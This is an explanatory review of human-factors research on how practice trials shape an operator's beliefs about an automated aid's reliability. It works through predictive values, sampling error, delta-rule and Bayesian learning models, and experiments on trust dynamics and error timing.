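# How practice trials shape an operator's beliefs about an automated aid's reliability, and whether to practise with one task or two

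## What an operator can learn about an aid from practice

An automated aid gives a person advice or an alarm on a task, but the person makes the final decision. For example, a drone observer may have to report any person visible in the drones' photo feeds. The aid scans the same photos and signals "danger" when it detects someone and "safe" when it does not. The observer can act on the signal at once or open the photos and look, which researchers call cross-checking. Cross-checking takes time that the observer also needs for steering the drones, and how often it is worth that time depends on how often the aid is right. Many operators have to work out how often the aid is right for themselves, from early use and from practice trials, which they do before the real work to get to know the task or the aid.

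Researchers in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, examine how people form beliefs about an aid's reliability and how far off those beliefs are. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory and online experiments. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed 96 papers, the earliest from 1992, that tried to bring people's trust into line with what a system could do. They found no field studies among them.

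### One aid over 100 trials

The aid's error counts in this example come from one condition of a drone experiment in *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024). Half of the 100 trials contain a threat.

| | Threat present | No threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid calls "danger" | 40 hits | 20 false alarms | 60 |
| Aid calls "safe" | 10 misses | 30 correct rejections | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

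A false alarm is a report of something that is not there. A miss is a "safe" call, or in many systems no signal, when something is there. The aid is right on 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 trials, so its reliability, the share of cases it gets right, is 70%.

That figure combines two kinds of call, which an operator should trust to different degrees. Of the 60 "danger" calls, 40 are true, which gives a positive predictive value of 40/60 = 0.67. Of the 40 "safe" calls, 30 are true, which gives a negative predictive value of 30/40 = 0.75. Weighting each value by how often the aid makes that call gives the overall figure: 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.70.

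Engineers often describe a detector by two other numbers. The hit rate is the share of threats that it catches, here 40/50 = 0.80, and the correct rejection rate is the share of harmless scenes that it passes, here 30/50 = 0.60. Both rates describe how often the detector is right given whether a threat is present. The observer knows the detector's call but not whether there is a threat, so they need the predictive values instead.

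The chance that a call is true also changes when the detector stays the same. In another of Schuler's conditions, the aid had the same hit rate and correct rejection rate, but only 10 trials in 100 contained a threat. It produced 8 hits, 2 misses, 36 false alarms and 54 correct rejections. A "danger" call was now true 18% of the time and a "safe" call 96% of the time, while overall reliability fell only from 70% to 62%. Real threats are usually rare, but experimenters include more of them so that they have enough to measure. A trainer who does the same can teach an observer that two in three alarms are true, which is correct for the practice trials, and then send that observer to a job where fewer than one in five are.

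*Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives a starker example. An airport scanner catches 95% of threats and passes 95% of harmless bags, and one bag in a hundred holds a threat. In 10,000 bags, the scanner flags 95 of the 100 threats and 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags, so 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are true. People find this inference hard even when given all the numbers. In principle, an operator who learns from experience can skip it by keeping count of how alarms turn out.

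### Belief, trust and behaviour

Perceived reliability is the operator's own estimate of how often the aid is right, usually given as a percentage. Researchers measure it by asking operators. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed ship-classification experiments in which participants moved a slider after every decision to give the probability that the aid's next classification would be correct. The slider ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50. Participants could easily leave it there without thinking, and doing so more than half the time was one of the signs of disengagement for which the researchers dropped 20 of 260 participants.

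Calibration is how closely the estimate matches the aid's true reliability. An observer who puts the 70% aid at 55% is 15 points too low. In the submarine periscope task of *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, an aid identified ships correctly in 48 of 96 images. It was right every time in clear weather, half the time in haze and never in fog. An operator who estimates 50% is perfectly calibrated but may not know that the aid's accuracy depends on the weather. An operator's mental model of the aid's reliability is the wider belief about how often, when and in what way it errs, and perceived reliability is one part of it.

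In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review whose definitions much of the field still uses, Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Beliefs about the aid shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust an aid and still not use it because switching it on takes too long. Calibration applies to trust as well, as the match between trust and what the aid can do. Lee and See add resolution, which is how much a person's trust differs between better and worse aids. Someone who trusts a 95% reliable aid barely more than a 60% reliable one has poor resolution, whatever their average level of trust.

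Researchers measure trust by self-report. Schuler, for example, had participants set a slider after each trial. Researchers measure dependence, which means following the aid whether it alarms or stays silent, by counting what operators do. Dependence consists of compliance, which is acting on the aid's alarms, and reliance, which is holding back when it is silent. (Many authors, including Lee and See, use "reliance" for dependence of any kind.) Schuler scored compliance only when a participant reported a threat after an alarm without opening the photos. If an experimenter cannot tell whether the operator looked, they cannot distinguish blind obedience from a check that confirmed the alarm.

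It can matter which of these one measures. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had 80 people judge whether images held more blue or more orange squares. Each person answered, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change the answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Trust ratings showed no reliable change in either group. Dependence, measured as how often people switched to the aid's answer when it differed from theirs, rose as the aid improved and fell as it declined. The evidence for this is limited, because the two trends differed clearly from each other but neither differed clearly from flat. Still, a trust questionnaire alone would have missed whatever these people had learned about the aid, and it is a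 poor substitute for asking them how often the aid is right.

### Too much use and too little

Researchers call overuse of automation "misuse" and underuse "disuse", following Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is relying on automation more than is justified, and disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped. Complacency is a common form of misuse in which an operator checks an automated system less often than its real error rate warrants.

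The definitions leave open what an aid "deserves", and researchers use different standards. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* judges each decision separately: accepting incorrect advice is misuse and rejecting correct advice is disuse. This is easy to score, but it relies on hindsight. If the drone observer has no time to open the photos and follows all 60 "danger" calls, the score shows 20 acts of misuse, whereas ignoring every call would have produced 40 acts of disuse. Following the calls was the sensible choice, provided that a miss is at least as bad as a false alarm. Another standard, which Schuler also describes, compares the aid with the unaided operator, so that trusting an aid less accurate than oneself is misuse and distrusting a more accurate one is disuse. The same behaviour can therefore be right for a novice and wrong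 for an expert.

Under either standard, fairly small errors of belief can change what an operator ought to do. Wickens and Dixon, in a 2007 synthesis that Schuler summarises, pooled 35 data points from 20 studies and put the break-even point at about 70% reliability, below which people did worse with an aid than without one. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* puts it at 70–75%. The drone aid's reliability is right around the break-even point, so an observer who believes it is 60% reliable will want to do without it, while one who believes it is 80% reliable will rely on it.

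### How little a short practice block shows

An ideal learner would see on every trial whether the aid was right, forget nothing and weigh all trials equally. If the aid errs at random with a fixed probability, even this learner would not estimate its reliability well from practice, and real operators will mostly do worse.

An aid that is right 95% of the time has a 0.36 chance (0.95^20) of making no mistakes in 20 trials. More than a third of operators would therefore finish a 20-trial practice block without seeing an error, and they could not tell from that experience whether the aid was perfect. An operator would need 59 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

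For weaker aids the trouble is imprecision. If an aid is right with probability p and the learner observes n outcomes, the observed share of correct calls scatters around p with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

About two in three estimates fall within one standard error of the aid's true reliability. If the aid is correct 80% of the time, an operator needs 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 64 practice trials to estimate its reliability with a standard error of 5 percentage points. Halving that error to 2.5 points takes four times as many trials, or 256.

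Practice blocks in experiments can be much shorter than that. Schuler's participants did 8 practice trials with both tasks before the main experiment. If an aid is correct 70% of the time, a reliability estimate based on 8 observed outcomes has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 8), or about 16 percentage points. About one learner in four would see the aid get 7 or all 8 right, and about one in five would see it get half or fewer right. These two groups would reasonably reach opposite views of whether to use the same aid.

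Estimates of the predictive values are even less precise, because each uses only part of the sample. Eight trials with the drone aid contain about 5 "danger" calls and 3 "safe" calls, which gives standard errors of 21 and 25 percentage points. When threats are rare, operators seldom see some kinds of error. In the condition with 10 threats per 100 trials, the aid misses 2, so an operator has a two-in-three chance of seeing no misses in 20 trials. If an aid works in clear weather but fails in fog, the operator needs a fair number of trials in each.

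A trainer can reduce the role of luck by setting in advance how many errors the aid makes in practice. In the ship-classification experiments, an aid with a nominal reliability of 75% was right on exactly 7 or 8 of every 10 ships, so every operator saw nearly the same share of correct calls. But operators can't tell from the trials alone that this share is representative, and one who doesn't know that the count was set has good reason to treat 8 trials as a small sample.

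Data on how people notice changes in an aid partly fit this picture. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, reanalysed an experiment in which 60 people inspected phone screens for scratches with an aid that was at first 75% or 90% reliable. After at least 60 training trials, its reliability either stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 percentage points without warning, and participants pressed a button when they thought it had declined. Tan and colleagues estimated how large a drop would have to be for half of the reports to have come in after a given number of trials. After 20 trials, the estimate was 16 to 18 points, which is an extrapolation because no one in the experiment met a drop of more than 10. After 100 trials, it was 2.5 points for the 75% aid and 4.6 for the 90% aid.

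The figure of 2.5 points seems to overstate how well participants could detect a decline. Over 100 trials, the error count of a 75% aid varies by about 4 in either direction by chance alone, so nobody could reliably detect 2.5 extra errors. In the fitted model, a typical participant had about a 31% chance by trial 100 of reporting a decline in a 75% aid that had not declined, so some of the apparent sensitivity is just readiness to report a decline. The gain from longer exposure is probably real, but smaller than the thresholds suggest.

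### One task or two

These calculations use observed outcomes, and a trial provides one only if the operator finds out whether the aid was right. That is easy when the aided task is the only task. But the drone observer also has to keep a drifting marker on target with a joystick, and in Schuler's set-up the photos and the marker were on separate displays, with a half-second delay for every switch. An observer who accepts "safe" and keeps steering learns nothing about the aid from that trial unless someone reports the result afterwards. Even then, the observer has to take in the report, remember it and connect it with the aid's output when the next trial is about to start.

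In single-task practice, operators practise the aided task alone. They can give more of their attention to the aid, so each trial might teach them more about it. But the job involves two tasks. In dual-task practice, operators do both at once, so they can find out how much worse they steer when they look at the photos, and can get better at doing both. An accurate belief about the aid may be of little use to someone who has never had to act on it while doing a second task. Trainers can rarely run 64 trials with an aid, let alone 256, so they have to decide whether to use the few they have on the aided task alone or to combine it with the operator's other work.

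## Ship classification: how beliefs about reliability change from trial to trial

An ideal learner gives every observed outcome the same weight. Testing whether people do this requires their estimate of the aid's reliability after every trial, but most earlier studies asked for it only after a block of trials. In three experiments with an aid that classified ships, students at the University of Western Australia gave an estimate after every trial. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reported the second and third experiments. Strickland and colleagues later fitted models of learning to the data from all three.

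### The task and the three experiments

The participant looks at a map of a stretch of sea on which small white circles mark ships. Each trial then runs as follows:

1. The display highlights one ship, and the participant assigns it to one of six classes, such as cargo vessel, by applying a set of rules.
2. The participant rates how confident they are in that answer.
3. The aid's own classification appears.
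4. The participant accepts or rejects it.
5. The screen shows the correct class and whether the participant and the aid were right.
6. On the same screen, the participant sets the reliability slider for the next ship.

The aid's errors were unrelated to the ships' features, so participants could learn how often it erred but not which ships it was likely to get wrong.

Each experiment changed the aid's reliability in steps, except in one condition that kept it constant. After exclusions, 240 participants remained across eight conditions.

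| Experiment | Condition | Ships 1–40 | Ships 41–80 | Ships 81–120 | Ships 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | 90% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1 | Low | 60% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 2 | Constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | Start-high | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| 2 | Start-low | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
| 3 | Large drop | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | Medium drop | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | Small drop | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% |

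Nobody warned the participants of the changes, so they could only notice them from the outcomes. The researchers told participants at the start of the third experiment that the aid's past record was 90%, but gave no figure in the other two experiments.

### Estimates that follow the truth late and incompletely

On average, estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but lagged behind it and did not fully reach it. Hutchinson and colleagues found that participants' estimates did not match the aid's reliability in the first phase of the second and third experiments. Participants who had experienced a period with a poor aid also gave lower estimates later, when the aid was good again.

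Part of the shortfall may come from the slider, which reset to 50 before every estimate. People asked for a number tend to stay close to one they have just seen, so someone who had fully learned that an aid was 90% reliable might still have given a lower estimate. Strickland and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They repeated their analysis allowing for systematic distortion in how people report probabilities, and their main conclusions about learning did not change.

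The most recent outcome had a large effect on participants' estimates, which psychologists call a recency effect. Participants gave higher estimates just after the aid had been right and lower ones just after it had been wrong. Within a block of ships, this was the wrong direction, because the researchers had fixed the number of correct calls per block, so each correct call left fewer for the remaining ships. In a block of ten ships with seven correct calls in random order, the aid had a 67% chance of being right on the next ship after a correct call (6 of the remaining 9) and a 78% chance after an error (7 of 9).

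In many jobs, the habit of giving recent outcomes more weight would serve an operator better. If an aid's sensors fail or an adversary tampers with it, its latest outputs are a better guide to its next one than its outputs from last month. An operator who weighted all outcomes equally would be slow to notice the change.

Participants' beliefs about the aid did not fully determine how they used its advice. They accepted the advice more readily when they thought the aid was more reliable than their own classification, so an operator's confidence in their own skill also matters. After participants had worked with a poor aid, perceived reliability and acceptance diverged. A trainer who corrects an operator's estimate of the aid's reliability therefore cannot assume that the operator's behaviour will change to match.

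### Learning from prediction errors

Psychologists have a simple model that produces both the lag and the recency effect. Under the delta rule, a person revises a belief after each outcome in proportion to how wrong the belief was:

new belief = old belief + learning rate × (outcome − old belief).

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the person's belief never changes, and at 1 it always equals the last outcome.

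Suppose an operator believes the aid is 90% reliable and has a learning rate of 0.1. If the aid errs, the new belief is 0.90 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.90) = 0.81, a fall of 9 percentage points. If it is right, the new belief is 0.90 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.91, a rise of 1 point. At a belief of 50%, an error and a success would each change the belief by 5 points. An error changes the belief more than a success does at 90% only because the error is more surprising there.

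Applying the rule repeatedly gives a weighted average of the starting belief and every outcome the operator has seen. With a learning rate of 0.1, the latest outcome has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. The starting belief has the remaining weight, which is (1 − learning rate)^t after t trials.

Because older outcomes count for less and less, the operator's belief keeps fluctuating however long they work with the aid. If the aid's reliability is p and the learning rate is α, the belief eventually varies around p with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) × α/(2 − α)). For an 80% reliable aid and a learning rate of 0.1, that is about 9 percentage points, the same precision as a plain average over 19 trials. Once the belief reaches this spread, more practice does not make it more precise, whereas the ideal learner's estimate keeps improving.

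### The version with two speeds

A model with a single learning rate fitted the students' estimates fairly well, but it could not reproduce both the strong effect of the latest outcome and the slow drift towards the aid's true reliability. The best-fitting rates were too low to match the effect of the latest outcome. When Strickland and colleagues raised the rate enough to match it, the model no longer fitted the slow drift.

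A "two-kernel" delta rule did better. In this model, a person keeps two running estimates that start at the same value, a slow one with a low learning rate and a fast one with a high learning rate. They normally report the slow estimate. When the two differ by more than a threshold, which suggests that the aid has changed, they report the fast estimate until the gap closes. Across the eight conditions, the mean slow rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.04, the mean fast rate from 0.11 to 0.44, and the mean threshold from 15 to 35 percentage points.

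Suppose that both estimates start at 90%, with a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 30 points. An error lowers the slow estimate to 87% and the fast one to 59%. The gap is just under the threshold, so the person reports 87%. A second error in a row lowers the estimates to 85% and 38%, and the person reports 38%. If the aid gets the next ship right, the fast estimate recovers to 60%, the gap narrows to 25 points and the person reports 85% again. Two errors in a row can therefore cause a large but brief drop in the reliability a person reports, with little change in their long-run belief.

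The slow estimate also accounts for the lag. In the start-high condition, the average starting belief was 74% and the average slow rate was 0.03. With those values, the slow estimate would on average reach 89% by ship 40, after 40 ships with the aid 95% reliable. It would fall to 65% by ship 80, after 40 ships at 55%, and rise to 86% by ship 120, after 40 more at 95%. In each phase, the estimate moves toward the aid's actual reliability but doesn't reach it, and it ends the second good phase lower than the first because of the bad phase in between. These figures use averages and leave out the fast estimate, so they don't describe any particular participant, but they show that slow learning alone can produce the pattern that Hutchinson and colleagues found.

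### Why counting does not describe people

The main alternative is that people count. In the Bayesian model that Strickland and colleagues tested, the aid has one fixed reliability, and the person's belief about it is a beta distribution, a curve over all values from 0 to 100%. The person starts as if they had already seen p correct calls and q errors. After N further trials, C of them correct, the mean of their belief is

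(p + C) / (p + q + N).

The formula uses only the total numbers of correct calls and errors. Two operators who start with the same belief and each see 30 correct calls and 10 errors therefore end with the same belief, even if one sees all the errors first and the other sees them last. This means the model cannot produce a recency effect.

A Bayesian learner of this kind also corrects a prediction error on every trial, but with a learning rate of 1/(p + q + N), which shrinks as N grows. A learner who starts with p = q = 1 and has seen 36 correct calls in 40 believes the aid to be 88% reliable, and one more error lowers that estimate by 2 percentage points. After 108 correct calls in 120, an error lowers it by only 0.7 points. Such a learner is slow to notice a change. In the start-high condition, they would still believe the aid to be 74% reliable after ship 80, although it had been only 55%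 reliable for the last 40 ships.

Strickland and colleagues also tested three models in which people consult their memory instead of keeping a running estimate. In one, a person recalls a single past outcome, more likely a recent one, and bases the estimate on that. In another, they use either the last outcome or the average of all of them. In the third, called contingent sampling, they look for earlier occasions when the aid had just had the same run of hits and errors, and recall what happened next. In the "if it ain't broke" model, by contrast, a person leaves the estimate alone until the evidence against it is strong, then decides that the aid has changed and starts again from the outcomes since the change. A baseline model included no learning.

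The researchers compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for every parameter, so a lower BIC is better. For each condition, the table shows how far each model's BIC, summed over participants, is above that of the best model.

| Condition | Two-speed delta rule | Delta rule | Recall of one outcome | Last outcome or average | "If it ain't broke" | Bayesian | Contingent sampling | No learning |
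|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0 | 342 | 990 | 679 | 1267 | 1016 | 4034 | 1214 |
| Low | 0 | 226 | 1147 | 728 | 982 | 873 | 5249 | 1124 |
| Start-high | 0 | 449 | 2171 | 1790 | 346 | 2089 | 3695 | 2276 |
| Start-low | 515 | 728 | 0 | 931 | 1436 | 1956 | 3942 | 2023 |
| Constant | 0 | 387 | 219 | 318 | 1416 | 1122 | 4648 | 981 |
| Large drop | 0 | 335 | 1549 | 1542 | 809 | 2645 | 3527 | 2978 |
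| Medium drop | 0 | 375 | 1950 | 1548 | 1013 | 1764 | 4218 | 2100 |
| Small drop | 0 | 87 | 97 | 171 | 502 | 376 | 3175 | 274 |

For a single participant, Strickland and colleagues treated a lead of about 2.3 points as conclusive. Each condition had about 30 participants, so a gap of 342 is roughly 11 points per participant. The two-speed rule won in seven of the eight conditions. It lost the start-low condition largely because one participant responded unusually, and it won there too when that person was excluded. Because one participant can change a summed score that much, the smaller gaps in the table deserve some caution.

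The constant condition is the best test of the Bayesian model, because the aid's reliability was fixed. Even so, the Bayesian model scored worse than the model with no learning. The two-speed rule fitted best, with an average fast rate of 0.44, as high as in any condition where reliability jumped up and down. These participants could not know that the aid was stable, and they kept reacting to its latest outcome as if its reliability might change.

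### Large differences between people

The summed scores don't show how much participants differed. One model fit clearly better than the rest for 83% of participants, but which model it was varied from person to person. Among these people, the two-speed rule, the best model for the group as a whole, fit best for 17% to 48%, depending on the condition. The simple delta rule fit best for 5% to 22%.

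The model with no learning fit best for between 4% and 47% of participants, depending on the condition. The share was highest in the small-drop condition, where some participants may have had a good reason not to learn. The researchers had told them that the aid was 90% reliable, which was true for 120 of the 160 ships. Others may not have tried to learn. In the low condition of the first experiment, where participants were given no initial reliability figure and the aid's reliability rose from 60% to 75%, the no-learning model still fit best for 30%.

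The "if it ain't broke" model fit best for 37% of the start-high group and for between 4% and 19% of the other groups. In the second experiment, the people it described best hardly reacted to the latest outcome but did learn over time. The model might fit experienced operators better. No participant saw more than 160 outcomes, whereas studies that favour the model usually involve thousands. Strickland and colleagues suggest that an expert who is sure of an aid has little reason to revise the estimate until something notable happens.

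The slider also affects how participants revise their estimates. In the 2014 study by Gallistel and colleagues that introduced the model, the slider stayed where the participant had last left it, so the easy option was to do nothing. This favours long pauses and sudden jumps. In the ship task, participants had to set the slider afresh each time, which favours small revisions. A later reanalysis of Gallistel's data that accounted for the slider found that a delta rule could explain them best.

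### Failures move trust more than successes

Researchers often find that trust builds slowly and falls quickly. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured this over 40 trials with 75 people. Participants first looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each. On each trial they then saw two pictures and chose the one they remembered. An aid that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable then recommended one of the two. Participants made a final choice, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. They knew that the aid was imperfect but not how reliable it was.

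Wrong recommendations lowered trust more than correct ones raised it. After a wrong recommendation, trust fell by an average of 5.0 points when the person switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and by 3.7 when they kept their right answer. After a correct recommendation, it rose by an average of 1.9 points when the advice saved the person from a mistake, and by 1.2 when they had already been right. The aid was equally accurate within each pair of cases, so trust partly depended on how useful or harmful the advice had been, not just on how often it was right.

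Trust may fall more after an error than it rises after a success even if people have no special sensitivity to errors, because the delta rule produces this difference with a single learning rate. Average trust after the last trial was 57 with the 70% aid, 74 with the 80% aid and 82 with the 90% aid, or about 71 overall. From a level of 71, a learning rate of 0.055 gives a fall of 3.9 points after an error and a rise of 1.6 after a success, both within the ranges that Yang and colleagues observed. The calculation is rough, because it treats trust like a probability and uses its level at the end of the experiment for all 40 trials.

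Some evidence counts against this reading too. Under the delta rule, the imbalance should grow with trust. An error should count 1.3 times as much as a success when trust is 57 and 4.4 times as much when it is 82. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of the aid's reliability on how far trust moved, but they had planned their sample to detect only large effects, so they may have missed such a difference. A direct test would compare errors and successes at the same level of trust, including levels below 50, where the delta rule predicts that successes should count for more.

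Older experiments do not settle the matter, because their participants saw very few errors. Yang and colleagues describe one by Lee and Moray in which a pump in a simulated pasteurising plant failed on 2 of 50 trials and trust dropped sharply each time. The delta rule also predicts a sharp drop when a failure follows 25 trials without a fault. Yang and colleagues found that failures still outweigh successes when an aid fails on 12 of 40 trials.

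### What this means for a block of practice

If operators learn roughly as these models describe, the effect of a practice block depends on their learning rate. The next table gives the weights for three rates: 0.03 (a typical slow rate in the ship experiments), 0.35 (a typical fast rate) and 0.1 (the rate in the worked example).

| Learning rate | Weight of last outcome | Weight of last 5 outcomes | Weight of starting belief after 8 trials | After 20 trials | After 64 trials |
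|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3% | 14% | 78% | 54% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 41% | 43% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 0.35 | 35% | 88% | 3% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The last trials of a block count most. Suppose an operator starts out believing the aid is 70% reliable, then practises on eight trials in which it makes two errors, so that it is right 75% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the operator's estimate ends at 77% if the errors come first and 68% if they come last. With a rate of 0.35, the figures are 95% and 41%. With a rate of 0.03, they are 72% and 71%, so the order hardly matters. Ending practice with a string of easy successes will tend to raise the operator's estimate, while ending with a demonstration of the aid's failures will tend to lower it.

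The two-speed rule suggests that much of this effect will pass. The fast estimate swings with the last few outcomes, and the operator returns to the slow one once the two agree again. But if perceived reliability is measured only once, straight after the last practice trial, the answer may reflect that trial more than the rest of the block. Strickland and colleagues also found that learning did not explain all the variation in the answers. The unexplained variation had a standard deviation of 10 to 21 points, depending on the condition. An average of several estimates, some taken after successes and some after errors, would be a better measure.

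In a short block, an operator's starting belief can matter more than how the aid performs. If one operator began at 50% and another at 90%, after the same eight trials they would still be 17 points apart with a learning rate of 0.1 and 31 points apart with a rate of 0.03. At the slower rate, the gap would shrink to 6 points after 64 trials. Eight trials are therefore too few to correct a wrong first impression, and they also provide little evidence about the aid's reliability.

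People start with different beliefs about the aid's reliability. In the two ship experiments where participants had no information about the aid, the fitted starting beliefs averaged between 58% and 78%, depending on the condition. In the experiment where they had heard that its record was 90%, the averages were between 77% and 84%. These averages are imperfect measures of what people thought beforehand. The 58% and the 78% come from the two groups of the first experiment, which had received the same instructions, and the fitted model somewhat exaggerated the difference between the groups on the very first ship. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, measured participants' general readiness to trust machines before they met the aid. This readiness still predicted trust in the aid after 40 trials, with trust 0.45 points higher for each extra point of readiness.

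All of this comes from people who had one task and saw the right answer every time. Strickland and colleagues suggest that operators under a heavier workload may stop tracking the aid for a while and fall back on their earlier estimate. In the delta rule, their learning rate would be zero on the trials they did not track. If an operator with a learning rate of 0.1 took in only 10 of 20 outcomes, their starting belief would keep 35% of its original weight after practice, compared with 12% if they took in all 20.

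## Which errors practice shows: number, order and visibility

In the ship experiments, students saw after every trial whether the aid had been right. Operators often have to notice errors themselves, and their practice may contain many errors or none. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, March 2026) examines how well people estimate an aid's reliability when their exposure to it and how noticeable its errors are vary. It covers both the calibration of these estimates and their sensitivity, which is how well people tell better aids from worse ones and corresponds to what Lee and See call resolution in trust.

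An operator can judge the difference between two aids correctly and still misjudge how reliable each one is, or the reverse. Someone who puts a 60% aid at 40% and an 80% aid at 60% has the difference exactly right but is 20 points too low on both. Someone who puts both at 70% is only 10 points off each time but cannot tell which aid to use. *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance On An Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) describes an earlier experiment in which Sanchez and his colleagues found this poor sensitivity in younger adults. Their estimates did not differ between an 80% and a 60% reliable aid, although the break-even point of about 70% lies between the two. Older adults' estimates did differ.

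### Early errors and late errors

Sanchez then tested whether the timing of errors matters. His 120 participants, half of them aged 18 to 24 and half 65 to 75, operated a simulated farm vehicle for an hour. An aid gave an alarm when it detected a deer ahead, and participants pressed a key to steer around the deer. They could check for deer themselves by holding down the space bar to view the field. While they held it down, they could not do their second task, keeping a drifting square away from the edges of a box.

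The hour consisted of 240 events of 15 seconds each. The aid was wrong on 11 of them, so it was 95.4% reliable. The errors all came in the first half hour for some participants, all in the second half hour for others, and throughout the session for others still. Participants estimated the aid's reliability and rated their trust in it once, at the end.

Those who had seen the errors late gave lower estimates and trusted the aid less than either of the other groups. The last error cannot explain this, because it came at minute 58 for both the late group and the group with errors throughout. Unlike the group with errors throughout, the late group had half an hour without a fault, after which the aid was right on 109 of their last 120 events, or 91%. Their estimates may have been lower because they gave recent events more weight, or because the sudden errors broke an expectation of perfect performance.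 Sanchez considers both explanations, but his design cannot separate them because the late errors always followed a faultless run.

The effect on estimates came from the older adults. Younger adults trusted the aid less after late errors, but their estimates did not differ reliably across the three groups. With only 20 younger adults per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. A learner who follows the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.03 would estimate the aid's reliability at a little over 90% after late errors and nearly 100% after early ones.

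Errors may also lower trust less when they come in a run. Sanchez recounts an experiment by Lee and Moray in which automation failed on trial after trial, and trust began to rise again while the automation was still failing. A failure after a period of good performance lowered trust significantly. If this holds more widely, a few errors in practice will each lower trust more if the trainer scatters them among long runs of successes than if the trainer shows them together.

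### Starting with a poor aid

Other experiments suggest that early errors can lower trust lastingly. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024) used the same colour-judging task as Holland and colleagues, again with one group whose aid improved from 50% to 100% reliable and another whose aid declined from 100% to 50%. Participants were not told whether they or the aid had been right. Trust started high and then fell in the group with the declining aid, and it also fell in the group with the improving aid.

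A later group started with an aid that was 70% reliable, and their trust rose as it improved. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should begin using an aid only once it is reasonably reliable. That advice may be right, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point, because the later group's aid was also more reliable overall. It was right 90% of the time across the session, compared with 75% for the group that started at 50%. It also reached 100% in the fourth of six blocks and stayed there, so the later group had 150 trials with a perfect aid, compared with 50 for the other group.

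Comparing an aid whose reliability rises with one whose reliability falls is fairer, because both are right equally often overall. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, made this comparison with 80 people who saw the correct answer after every trial. The group whose aid began perfect trusted it more throughout, even when it was getting half the images wrong. Neither group's trust followed the changes in reliability.

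The evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than the reported p-value of under 0.001 implies. The test has 452 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of independent observations it assumes, but there were only 80 participants. The analysis seems to have counted each person's six blocks as separate observations, which makes a difference between groups look more certain than it is. This can also hide changes within a person, so the finding that trust stayed flat deserves some caution too.

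Even so, early errors had no lasting effect on estimates or trust in Sanchez's experiment, while a bad first block did in Holland and Neyedli's. One likely reason is that their aid started out much worse. Sanchez's aid made 11 errors in its first 120 events, so it was still useful. Holland and Neyedli's was right on 25 of its first 50 two-way choices, which is no better than chance, and someone who decides to disregard such an aid may stop keeping track of its reliability. However, participants' accuracy in both groups rose and fell with the aid's reliability, so they did continue to use it to some extent.

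### Errors the operator can see without help

Without feedback, an operator can only compare the aid's answer with their own. How much they learn from this depends on how good they are at the task. Suppose there are two possible answers, the operator is right with probability h, the aid is right with probability r, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the share of trials on which they agree is

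hr + (1 − h)(1 − r).

| Operator's own accuracy | Agreement with a 50% aid | Agreement with a 75% aid | Agreement with a 100% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 55% | 60% |
| 75% | 50% | 63% | 75% |
| 95% | 50% | 73% | 95% |

An operator who is right 75% of the time and treats every disagreement as the aid's mistake will estimate a perfect aid's reliability at 75%. If the aid's reliability rises from 50% to 100%, the operator's estimate will rise by only half as much. For an operator who is right 60% of the time, it will rise by a fifth as much. The operator's estimates are therefore less well calibrated and less sensitive to changes in reliability, however many trials they complete.

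Real operators can judge an aid better by giving more weight to its disagreements with them on cases where they feel sure. Rittenberg and colleagues found that reliability influenced trust more when participants were more confident in their own ability. This would be expected if confident people judged the aid better, but the confidence ratings alone cannot show that they did.

The table also shows why operators can form different impressions of the same aid from easy and hard practice cases. On an easy case, the operator knows the answer and sees the aid's error, but on a hard case they may make the same mistake as the aid, or blame the aid when they are wrong. A trainer who gives no feedback but wants operators to notice the aid's errors therefore has to include some errors on easy cases.

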